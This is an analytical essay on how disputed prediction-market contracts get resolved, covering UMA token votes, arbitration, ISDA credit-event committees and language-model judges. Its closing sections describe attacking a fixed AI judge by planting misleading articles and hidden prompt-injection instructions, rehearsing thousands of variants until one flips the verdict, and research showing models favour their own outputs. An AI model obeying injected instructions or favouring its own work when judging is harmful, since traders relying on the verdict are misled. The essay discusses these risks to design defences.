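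Under the market's criteria, quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), an agreement counted if it explicitly said hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease" or otherwise clearly signalled a lasting end to them. Buyers of Yes pointed to both governments' statements that they had a deal. Buyers of No replied that the memorandum contained a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later talks. After the deadline, Trump said that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

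Yes was easier to justify from the text than from the title. Hostilities that "have ended" may start again, so an agreement could satisfy the first half of that sentence without being permanent. But someone who read only the title would be unlikely to call a 60-day ceasefire a permanent peace.

On 17 June, with voting still open, more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes. Struct (2026) showed traders pricing Yes at 100% at around the same time, so the verdict was practically certain. It also showed Yes at 100% in three versions of the question with later dates. Four markets with about $225 million in combined trading therefore depended on one interpretation of "permanent".

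Traders and commentators were clearly divided, despite the 99% vote. UMA's penalties can turn a small lead into near-unanimity, so we can't tell from that figure how many voters would have chosen Yes if they had been judging alone.

### When Polymarket tells voters what a question means

In practice, UMA holders don't always decide the outcome on their own, as the market on whether Trump had talked to Xi shows. When asked whether the two had spoken about the Iran war, Trump said "I have", but Chinese state media, which often reports such calls, never confirmed one. At the end of March, Polymarket published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting that they had talked. According to Devor, dozens of voters then switched sides. The market, which had about $12 million at stake, resolved No.

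Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent. Voters should consider it but don't have to follow it, as the minerals verdict showed. Still, it gives them an obvious answer to converge on. That can protect a question from a large token holder, but it can also let a few Polymarket employees decide the outcome after people have bet.

The same thing would probably happen with the $10 million contract on whether AI is as good as professional forecasters. If voters split evenly between two readings, neither could reach 65%, and a holder with a tenth of the votes could put one ahead for the second round. Polymarket could end the deadlock by announcing which reading it had meant, but then its staff would have decided the contract. If the criteria instead specified the ten-bot team's score, a false Yes would be obvious. An attacker might spend $7.8 million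 on tokens to win at most $10 million, and the tokens might then lose most of their value.

### What Polymarket has changed

In August 2025, Polymarket moved to a version of the oracle that lets only approved accounts propose verdicts. The first list had 37 accounts, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Anyone can still challenge a proposal.

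Limiting proposals to a list of experienced proposers is a sensible way to reduce premature proposals, which cause many disputes. It does little for disputes about meaning, because experienced proposers know no better than anyone else what "suit" or "permanent" was supposed to mean. Some critics objected that the list gave too much control to a small group, and others said that clearer rules would do more good. The change also let Polymarket adjust the bond and the challenge period for individual markets, according to PolymarketGuide's *Why the Changes Were Made*. A bond that grew with the market's size would make frivolous challenges more expensive, but it would also keep out people who had spotted a real mistake and couldn't afford the bond.

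Polymarket no longer uses UMA for some markets. Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over a short period now use average prices from Chainlink, a data service, and anyone who applies the formula to the same prices gets the same answer. A spokesperson told Barron's that UMA holders play no part on Polymarket's separate US platform. PolymarketGuide's *Oracles* describes a Markets Team of employees who create and resolve markets and write their rules.

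In November 2026, Polymarket (2026) announced that its Python and Rust software would support a new generation of contracts. UMA holders remain part of the process. Polymarket's rules at the end of that month still sent a question to them after a second challenge, and the November notes gave developers estimated end times for UMA votes. In December, a contract on whether anyone would move bitcoin from wallets attributed to its anonymous inventor entered "final review" after challenges to two proposed outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

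The new design gives more power to people who don't vote. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company that audited UMA's link to the new contracts in July, reports that UMA's team opens each request for a verdict and chooses its bond, and that only a trusted resolver can make the result final. While discussing a technical fault that might leave markets stuck, it also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can resolve a market directly. UMA fixed the fault, but Polymarket could still decide a market itself if this power also applies in ordinary disputes. The contracts set no limit on how long a market may stay unresolved, so traders depend on these people to act.

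Two losing traders also took Polymarket to court in July 2026 over its No verdict on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin by the end of May, according to *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (Haberler, 2026). They argue that the verdict was wrong because Strategy's official filing disclosed a sale. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026), written a day later about apparently the same case, reports the allegation that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

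The suit is against Polymarket, although anonymous token holders cast the votes. According to Chepkova, using outside voters had helped the company argue that its international platform was decentralised and beyond the reach of US regulators. It becomes harder to argue that somebody else made the decision the more Polymarket's staff choose the proposers, adjust the bonds and issue clarifications that voters follow.

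## What arbitration practice offers

The two traders who sued Polymarket are asking a public court to decide what a contract meant. Companies often avoid going to court by agreeing in advance to send disputes to private judges, and lawyers have spent generations working out how to choose those judges and keep them honest.

### Arbitration or an expert's answer

In arbitration, each side puts its case to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision called an award. Expert determination is narrower, with the two sides referring a particular matter to a specialist. The specialist's answer binds them unless they have agreed otherwise, according to *What is Expert Determination?* by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, which offers both procedures. Connerty, in *Expert Determination*, writes that people in England have used experts this way for hundreds of years, and gives the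 example of oil companies recalculating their shares of a field. Mondaq's *Effective Dispute Resolution* gives two more examples, valuing a company's shares and deciding whether a builder deserves more time.

An expert can often work without a hearing and give a figure without reasons. English courts generally let even a mistaken answer stand if the expert honestly answered the question in the contract. These limits are worth accepting for the sake of speed when the two sides agree on the question, such as how much oil lies under each company's land, but not when they disagree about what the question is.

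Suppose a hospital promises a software company a bonus if its system is "as good as a radiologist" at reading mammograms. If the contract specifies 2,000 scans, a comparison with the hospital's own radiologists and a largest acceptable shortfall in cancers found, a statistician can determine within weeks whether the system qualifies. If the contract's only standard is "as good as a radiologist", the hospital may argue that radiologists also compare a scan with older ones and advise surgeons, while the company argues that the phrase is about spotting cancer. Expertise in radiology doesn't settle which meaning the two sides agreed to. This dispute suits arbitration, because each side can argue about what the words meant when they signed. The arbitrators could then leave the measuring to a statistician.

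### What each safeguard prevents

Many contracts adopt the Arbitration Rules published by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each side appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third, who presides. Neither side can then pick the whole tribunal. If one side refuses to appoint anybody, an outside authority does it, so refusing doesn't stop the case. (Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, never published how they would choose their AGI panel.)

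Arbitrators must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and either side can ask the outside authority to remove them. The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest, revised in 2024, sort common situations into red, orange and green lists. Someone with a significant financial interest in the outcome can't serve, even if both sides consent. Arbitrators have to disclose any public position they have taken on the case, but usually don't have to if they have only published a general legal opinion on an issue in it.

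Under these guidelines, a researcher with a large Yes position in a contract on AI could not judge it, and one who had posted that it should resolve Yes would have to disclose the post. Many of the UMA voters whom Barron's found betting on disputes they voted on would have had to abstain.

The UNCITRAL rules also give each side a reasonable opportunity to present its case, and anything one side sends the tribunal must go to the other. Otherwise, a company could privately show the arbitrators an impressive test score, and the other side would have no chance to point out that the test questions were in the system's training data. The tribunal must give written reasons unless the parties waive them, which makes it harder to pick a winner and justify the choice afterwards.

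Courts then enforce the award with little review. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which lets a court refuse to enforce a foreign award only on a few grounds, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate, a party who had no chance to present its case, a tribunal that exceeded its remit, or a conflict with public policy. A court can't refuse because the tribunal misread the contract. This stops a rich loser from arguing the whole case again in court, but an honest mistake usually stands. The Global Legal Post's *Mexico* counts the loss of an appeal among arbitration's drawbacks. The convention doesn't cover an ordinary expert determination, so the winner may have to sue on the contract to enforce it.

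### Committees that rule on credit events

A credit default swap works roughly like insurance on a company's debt. The seller pays the buyer if the company has a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy or certain kinds of restructuring. Many firms hold identically worded swaps on the same company, so one verdict has to apply to all of them, as in a prediction market.

*The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review by the law firm Linklaters for ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, describes how the market worked before it had these committees. Until 2009, each buyer had to notify its own seller that a credit event had occurred, and the seller could dispute it. Many firms had bought protection from one firm and sold it to another, so one dispute could hold up payments along a whole chain. Since 2009, five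 regional committees have given verdicts that bind everyone who trades on standard terms.

The members are firms. The rules provide for ten dealers, chosen broadly by how much they trade, and five investors, but fewer are willing to serve. In DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026), the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa has eight dealers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, and three investors: Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO.

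A verdict on a credit event needs 80% of the votes, which is 12 out of 15 on a full committee and 9 out of 11 on the current one. ISDA (2012) presented this threshold as a safeguard against either the buyers or the sellers of protection. If neither answer reaches 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers, whose decision is binding. Linklaters counted only four such reviews up to April 2024. Over five years, the committees answered about a fifth of their 142 questions within a week and 57% within 30 days.

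### The split over Ardagh

In 2025 the packaging company Ardagh was negotiating to replace its debt with new debt and shares. Under the standard definitions, a restructuring can be a credit event once the company has agreed on it with enough debtholders "to bind all holders". By 29 September, holders of more than 90% of two main classes of notes had agreed, but the deal still had conditions to meet and wasn't completed until 12 November. On 7 October, a market participant asked the committee whether a credit event had already occurred.

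Four dealers voted Yes and the other seven members voted No (Alderson, *Ardagh CDS trigger referred to external panel after splitting DC*). Participants then asked the same question for three later dates. In November the committee voted on all four versions, splitting 4–7, 4–7, 5–6 and 5–6 (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, *Determinations Committee Decision*, 2025). All 11 members agreed that a credit event had occurred by 12 November, so they disagreed only about the date.

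The date of the credit event affected the payout. A seller of protection pays the difference between the debt's face value and its auction price, and Ardagh's old notes were about to disappear in the exchange. A credit event dated before the exchange made it easier for buyers to argue that those notes should set the price. Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) gives an estimate of more than $3.5 billion in gross notional value across 1,100 contracts. While the committee deliberated in October, the upfront price of five years' protection rose from 15% to 19.25% of the amount covered.

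Three senior English barristers took the case. They received four sets of written arguments for Yes and two for No, and heard one advocate for each side on 9 December. The External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025), issued six days later, was a unanimous Yes.

The No side had argued that outstanding conditions prevented the agreement from binding everyone, unless they were mere formalities. When the barristers asked how to tell which conditions mattered, its advocate also suggested asking whether a condition was material, likely to be met or within the company's control. The panel wrote that "a test which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive". It preferred a reading that avoided the distinction, under which the agreement bound all holders as soon as enough of them had signed up, whatever conditions remained. The panel accepted the odd consequence that a credit event could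 follow from a deal the company never completed.

The barristers on the panel also said in their reasons what they didn't know. Each side argued that its reading would be better for the market, and the panel replied that it couldn't judge this without data or expert evidence. It declined to rely on earlier committee verdicts because the information about them was too "skeletal".

The panel overturned a 7–4 majority (64%) on the question as first asked. According to the law firm Orrick, which wrote about a 2016 review, the rules then required a unanimous panel to overturn a majority of more than 60%. If that rule still applied, one dissenting barrister would have preserved the No.

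The verdict came 69 days after the question. Arini, a fund that had sold protection on Ardagh, then disputed whether one class of old notes should count in the auction, and lost (Bloomberg Law, *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh's Auction*, 2026). The committee published the final auction terms on 2 March 2026, nearly five months after the question (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, *Ardagh Packaging Finance PLC*).

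### Members who trade what they judge

Committee members often hold swaps on the companies they rule on. They still have to vote, unless the company is the member itself or an affiliate. The legal scholar Dan Awrey, quoted in the ISDA review, warned that dealers might "vote their book", meaning vote for the outcome that benefits their own positions. Under the rules, the person casting a firm's vote may know the firm's position and discuss the case with its traders. Several members told Linklaters that they followed stricter rules of their own, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

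Members reply that in-house lawyers cast the votes, and that a self-serving interpretation could cost the firm money in the next case. That argument is fair for a big dealer, which buys and sells protection on hundreds of companies, but weaker for investment firms, which are more likely to bet in one direction. Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO voted No in every split vote on Ardagh, but their positions aren't public, so the votes alone aren't evidence of self-interest.

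Linklaters concluded that conflicts of interest were the greatest risk to the system, and most of the regulators it interviewed called them their main concern. Linklaters proposed adding independent members to the committees and letting a simple majority refer a question to an independent panel. ISDA reported broad support for both ideas after a consultation. In July 2025 the committees voted to create a separate body to govern their rules (O'Malia, 2025, *Strengthening DC Governance*).

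Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, would have committees try to publish the key factors behind their verdicts, though normally not dissenting views. This would add detail to a sparse record. In June, ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would administer the committees, and its general counsel mentioned a planned move towards a "non-market-participant decision-making body". The industry plans to use judges with nothing at stake, after relying for 17 years on a high voting threshold to restrain judges who had a stake in the outcome.

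The review also took a position on whether to follow a contract's text or its purpose. Under English law, a contract means what a reasonable reader would have understood it to mean, given background that all its users could be expected to know. Commercial sense can help to choose between two possible readings, but the drafter's private intention doesn't count. Linklaters advised against letting committees also consider "market expectations", because the idea is too vague for verdicts to be predictable. A judge following this approach would consider a purpose stated in a forecasting question and ignore one that the author revealed after people had bet.

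### Making the tribunal pick one side's number

Arbitrators who can choose any figure may be tempted to split the difference, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate. In final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for some players' salaries, each side submits a figure and the tribunal has to choose one of the two.

Suppose two sides are negotiating the margin in a question about AI, meaning how far it can trail professional forecasters and still count as "as good". The side expecting to bet on Yes proposes a large margin b, and the other side proposes a small one, a. The tribunal picks the number closer to the margin it thinks fair, so b wins if the fair margin is above (a + b) ÷ 2. Raising b makes a win more valuable but less likely. If both sides think the tribunal's figure follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and every extra point of margin is worth the same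 to them, their best offers are this far apart:

b − a = σ × √(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

If the two sides expect a figure of 4 points, give or take 1, they should propose about 5.25 and 2.75. Each would prefer a more extreme figure, but an extreme offer would probably lose.

Final-offer arbitration works only while nobody knows the results. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the bots pass a non-inferiority test with any margin above about 5.5 points. Once both sides know that, one will propose 5.6 and the other 5.4. Both numbers look reasonable, but one pays the entire contract to Yes and the other pays it to No. The verdict then depends on whether the tribunal thinks a fair margin is above or below 5.5, as it would have without the offers. Final-offer arbitration can therefore help set a threshold before trading opens, but it doesn't help resolve a dispute about one afterwards.

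The Ardagh panel worked under a similar restriction. It had to choose one of the two positions as the "better answer", so it could not compromise, but it could still choose its reasons. It rejected the Yes side's first argument and accepted the second.

### A Kleros verdict in a Mexican court

Arbitration can also give legal force to a verdict by anonymous token holders. In September 2020, a landlord and a tenant in Mexico signed a lease that named an arbitrator and required him to send any dispute to Kleros, the blockchain service whose jurors stake tokens, and incorporate its decision into his award. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* reports that he referred a dispute on 3 November, received Kleros's decision on 23 November after three jurors had voted, and issued the award four days later. The jurors sided with the landlord, and a Mexican court enforced the award on 28 May 2021.

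According to Virues's *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?*, which Kleros published, the court checked that neither the arbitration clause nor the procedure broke any statute. It didn't have to decide whether Kleros's jurors were right, or even whether they were suitable judges. Mexican judges can't review the merits of an award, according to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025*, and the part of this award containing the decision didn't mention Kleros.

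Arbitration law gives the parties a lot of freedom over procedure. The Wolters Kluwer article suggests that they could agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, with the arbitrator as referee, if public policy allowed it. But a reader commented that the tenant in a case the article discusses had probably not resisted enforcement, so the case doesn't establish what a court would do if the loser objected.

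A prediction market could use the same arrangement when the money is in an ordinary bank account, where no blockchain program can release it. The arbitrator would then be the only person checking that the vote was fair. That is difficult if the jurors are anonymous, because the arbitrator can't tell whether any of them had bet on the outcome.

### A bet about cultured meat

Arbitration between two people can be much simpler. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris, both part of the effective altruism movement, bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021.

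Near the deadline, it was unclear how the bet should resolve. "Regularly" could refer to the period just before the deadline or to any earlier period. The company SuperMeat served cultured meat in a test kitchen, but a test kitchen may not count as a restaurant, and the company gave the food away at first, which may not count as selling. The bet went to an arbiter, who had to define the terms more precisely before applying them and still wasn't certain that the verdict was correct.

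For a friendly bet, leaving the definitions to an arbiter can take less work than writing a page of them in advance. This approach would have suited a similar Metaculus question, *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), less well, because 679 people forecast on it. Metaculus resolved the question Yes in December 2020.

### Arbitrating the $10 million question

A tribunal could make progress on the contract about AI and professional forecasters despite its vague criteria. It might decide that a reasonable trader would have taken "professional forecasters" to mean people like Metaculus's professionals, which would favour the contest involving those professionals over the open Metaculus Cup.

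Arbitration would also bring a standard of proof. In a commercial case, the side making a claim usually has to show that it is more likely true than not. The ten-bot team finished 0.26 points behind, with a standard error of about 3.2. If the tribunal allowed a shortfall of 3 points and started with no view about the teams, the chance that the bots were truly no more than 3 points behind would be about 80%. The tribunal would rule Yes, although the same data fail a non-inferiority test at the usual 5% level. Any allowance above 0.26 points would put the chance over 50%, so the case would largely depend on whether "as good as" permits any shortfall at all.

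Here is a rough budget, using assumed hours and rates:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three arbitrators | 80 hours each at $800 | $192,000 |
| Two legal teams | 300 hours each at $700 | $420,000 |
| Two statisticians as witnesses | 60 hours each at $400 | $48,000 |
| Administration and hearing | | $40,000 |
| Total | | $700,000 |

Arbitration would cost 7% of the money at stake. If one contract in 50 went to arbitration, an exchange could cover the cost with a 0.14% fee on all contracts of this size. The same procedure would be far too expensive for a $50,000 contract. If the criteria already specified the contest and the margin, a single statistician working 50 hours at $500 an hour could decide the question for $25,000.

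Like a large bond, this price would discourage weak challenges. A trader who would gain $1 million by winning and pay the whole bill after losing should challenge only if the chance of winning is at least 41%. The price would also shut out traders with little at stake, so the exchange would have to pay for some cases itself.

A dispute that began on 31 December 2026 would end around 10 March 2027 if it took as long as the Ardagh case. The delay would cost the winners about $95,000 in interest at 5% a year.

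Arbitration rules assume that each side can appoint an arbitrator and hire a lawyer, which thousands of anonymous traders can't do together. The Ardagh review suggests a solution. The exchange could pay one advocate to argue for Yes and another for No, accept written arguments from any trader, and let an outside body choose the tribunal. Arbitrators couldn't easily disclose links to traders they couldn't identify, but they could declare their own positions, and the exchange could require the largest traders to identify themselves to whoever administers the case.

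Bribing the tribunal would probably cost more than the $200,000 estimated earlier for an exchange employee. An attacker needs two of the arbitrators' votes. If each bribe again carries a 10% risk of discovery, discovering either one exposes both arbitrators, and each would lose $3 million if caught, the two votes would cost about $1.14 million. If one arbitrator already favoured Yes, the attacker would need only one bribe, at about $300,000. Written reasons wouldn't necessarily expose the bribery, because a skilled lawyer could write a respectable opinion for either answer.

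Many awards stay confidential, and the UNCITRAL rules generally let a tribunal publish one only if all parties consent. If an award is confidential, a trader considering next year's version of the question would learn who won but not how the tribunal interpreted "as good as". Rulings can slow drift in how a question is interpreted only if people can read them. An exchange could fix this by including consent to publication in the contract's terms before anyone trades.

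## Language models as judges

Arbitrating the $10 million contract might cost $700,000. UMA's experimental Truth Bot, which uses a language model to resolve Polymarket questions, costs about half a cent per question, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis by Tarun Kota. At that price, a platform could get a verdict with written reasons on every question, however small.

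### How a model reaches a verdict

The model receives the question, its resolution criteria, the deadline and some evidence. In Kota's tests, the evidence was up to ten web pages per question, each with a title, a publication date and extracts. The model then returned yes or no, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an explanation.

The dates matter because a page from before an event can't show whether it happened. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before January 2026. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. Three models treated the lack of a report as evidence that the index had not risen that far, and answered No.

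UMA's bot has more stages. According to UMA (2025), questions about prices and sports scores go to a short program that fetches the figures from a data service, and most others go to a language model that searches the web. Another component checks the answer and can return it with a hint about what went wrong. After four failures, the bot answers "Too Early", waits five minutes and tries again. It also rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome. This catches some bad data, but it also lets a trader block a correct answer by holding the wrong outcome's price at 85 cents or more.

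In mid-2025 the bot ran alongside human proposers with no money at stake. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that it was about 95% accurate when early or ambiguous cases were excluded, and 78% accurate when they were included. The lower figure is more relevant here, because ambiguous cases most need a judge. People who propose answers to UMA's oracle are right 98.2% of the time, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). UMA says it wants AI to propose answers and humans to decide.

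### Three trials

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that someone had challenged and that had since resolved. Each model searched the web and answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official outcome in 232 markets, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within four markets of that, while GPT-4o matched 78%.

A model can match UMA's official outcome and still be wrong. If 13 of the 259 official outcomes were wrong, DeepSeek's accuracy would be between 84.6% (if it repeated all 13 mistakes) and 94.6% (if it avoided them all). A model that correctly ruled No on the Ukrainian minerals contract would be marked wrong in such a comparison. The researchers also only instructed the models not to use information published after the decision, so a model could still have seen a report of the verdict. Some of the cases were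 probably easy, because a case needed only one challenge to be included, whereas a vote on the outcome requires two.

Kota tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 Kalshi questions, using Kalshi's verdicts as the correct answers. Always answering No would have scored 59%. The three models each scored between 81.2% and 82.4%, and a vote weighted by their confidence scored 83.43%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would score about 91%, according to the jury theorem. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

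One reason is that all three read the same pages. When the search missed the news that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, they all ruled that he hadn't. They also interpreted evidence in similar ways. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was Yes, and the evidence implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered No because no page explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law.

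In a second design, each model read the other two's arguments and could change its answer. Accuracy was only about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. But by the thesis's own counts, only 88 individual answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which can't account for a seven-point drop. Accuracy was also lower before any debate, when unanimous answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the first design. Something other than persuasion probably caused most of the drop.

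The most useful result concerns when to ask a person:

| Three models voting separately | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% |

A platform could accept the first row automatically, which covers 47% of the questions, and send the rest to staff. Out of 1,000 questions, the models would then settle 474 and get about ten wrong. If a person needs 13 minutes per question, this saves about 100 hours of work. (Kota set the line between high and lower confidence at the median for these same questions, so the rule might do worse on new ones.)

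The difference in accuracy would also affect forecasts. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and the judge is equally likely to err whether or not it happens. By the earlier formula, the right forecast is about 20% if the judge is right 83.43% of the time, and 7% if it is right 97.87% of the time.

The 13-minute figure comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. For that paper, Nikos Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them months later. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro judged each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 verdicts and found four errors. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

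The expert found only three questions in the sample that should have been annulled, and the system missed two of them, which accounts for half of its four errors. On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. The questions were also unusually clear, because the system had started with 14,073 and kept only those that other AI agents rated "great" for lack of ambiguity and "very certainly" resolvable by an agent. Its 95% accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a contract whose criteria only repeat its title.

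Hardly any of the questions in these trials seem to be about what AI can do. Only ten of Kota's 1,189 were about science and technology, and the weighted vote got six of them right. None of the 12 topics in the FutureSearch set is AI, and the largest categories of dispute in Wen's data are sports, politics and cryptocurrency. All three trials used models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably find better evidence and misread less of it, so error rates in late 2026 are likely to be lower. But a better model can't work out what an author meant by "as good as" if the author never decided.

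### Spotting a bad question in advance

A model could also help before trading opens, by identifying wording that will cause a dispute. Wen and colleagues tested this on 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that wording is a weak guide to later disputes.

Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* found a stronger signal. The team had GPT-4.1 grade a sample of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts for ten possible faults, then trained a statistical model on those grades and the record of disputes. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The best predictors of a dispute were a vaguely defined core question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and an unidentified source.

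The studies measured different things. Wen's models guessed directly after seeing 12 examples, while the Free Systems model learned from many past disputes. Wen's models also faced a harder task because Free Systems left out challenges to premature proposals, which depend on a proposer's impatience and can't be predicted from the contract's text. The Free Systems result may still be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4.1 could have known about famous disputes when it graded the contracts.

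Kalshi already uses an AI agent, Harrison, to review draft contracts, flag ambiguous wording and suggest changes before a market opens, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*.

### Choosing the judge when the market opens

In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes choosing a language model as the judge in advance. The contract would name the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may use, and a blockchain would record all three before anyone traded. Hall argues that the model would have no financial stake in the outcome and that nobody could bribe it. It would make mistakes, but traders who knew its usual errors could allow for them in the price.

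Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in this sector. The firm's crypto arm led funding rounds for Gensyn, which runs a market with AI judges, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Fortune reported that the crypto arm also funded Kairos, which makes tools for prediction-market traders. Hall is also behind Free Systems.

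Traders can test a fixed language model judge before they bet, which they can't do with a panel or token vote. For example, before betting on a question that compares AI with professional forecasters, a trader could give the model a hypothetical result in which the bots finish 2 points behind and see how it rules. The question would then have a much more definite meaning, even if its text stayed vague.

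This works only if the model gives the same answer each time, and Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that it may not. Computers round numbers as they add them, so when a chip performs thousands of calculations at once, small changes in their order can change the output. In Wen's trial, Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets, but GPT-4o did so in only 64%. Whoever runs an inconsistent judge can run it repeatedly and publish only the answer they want. If a model answers Yes one time in five, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one Yes. The contract should therefore fix the number of runs and require that all of them count.

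Gensyn's market, Delphi, opened in April 2026 and offers two kinds of judge. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* explains that commercial models can search the web, but nobody can repeat their verdicts exactly. The other kind runs in software that makes every run identical and produces a receipt anyone can check. Those models can't search, so the question's creator looks up the facts and pastes them into the prompt. In Gensyn's example, the creator of a question about whether oil will exceed $120 enters a price of $107. If the creator entered a false price of $121, the receipt would still confirm that the model had processed the figure correctly.

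The creator also chooses the model, writes the prompt and holds a position in the market, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*. On a vague question, a creator could sway the result without lying by trying several models, picking one that leans their way and supplying accurate articles that support only their side.

### Attacking a known judge

An attacker who can't bribe the model can try to change what it reads. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the contract resolved, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. The contract paid out on Yes, and the advance vanished from the map. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a staff member. A model that followed the same criteria would probably have made the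 same mistake. Requiring the judge to check the source on three separate days, or to find a second independent source, would make a brief edit much less useful to an attacker.

Web pages can also carry hidden instructions to a model (prompt injection). Fixing the judge in advance makes both attacks easier to prepare, because the attacker can rehearse them. Testing 10,000 versions of a misleading article costs $50 at half a cent a run, or $5,000 with a model a hundred times as expensive. If one version in 1,000 flips the verdict, the attacker is almost certain to find one. They still have to get the article into the judge's evidence, and most of the expense is in planting it. Hall acknowledges that this may be feasible with smaller news sites. A human tribunal is harder to rehearse against because nobody can question it 10,000 times beforehand.

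Keeping the prompt secret until the verdict would make rehearsal harder, but it would also prevent honest traders from testing the judge. A compromise is to publish the model and prompt but draw the sources at random from a long list after trading closes.

The chosen model may also become unavailable before the contract ends. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. An open contract that named it as judge would have had to switch models after people had bet, or be annulled. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but an attacker can also use a copy to test ways to sway the judge, without a company noticing thousands of strange requests.

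Shared errors matter more if many contracts use the same judge. Hall suggests that platforms converge on well-tested defaults, which would make contracts easier to compare. But a shared default would also let an attacker reuse one successful trick on every contract that uses it. Adding judges from other companies would help less than it seems, given how often Kota's models failed together. Having each judge run its own search would probably help more, so that one missing or planted article didn't mislead them all.

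### When a model judges AI

A language model can have a conflict of interest when it judges a question about AI. According to Gensyn's *What is Delphi?*, Delphi began as a market for betting on which AI models would perform best, with another model scoring them.

Several experiments have tested whether models favour their own writing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did. For an early version of Claude, the difference was about 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no preference for its own answers, and the researchers had too little data to be sure of a general bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to get better at recognising their own summaries, and found that the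 better a model recognised them, the more it favoured them.

A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) by using mathematical, factual and programming questions with known answers. Much of the capable models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when a strong model got a question wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

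The judges in these experiments compared pieces of text, whereas a resolver usually reads scores and news reports. The results are most relevant when the judge has to assess the work itself, for instance by deciding whether a bot's written forecasts are as well reasoned as a professional's. Hiding the names wouldn't be enough in that case, since a model may recognise its own style. Replacing company names with letters should work better when the evidence is a table of scores.

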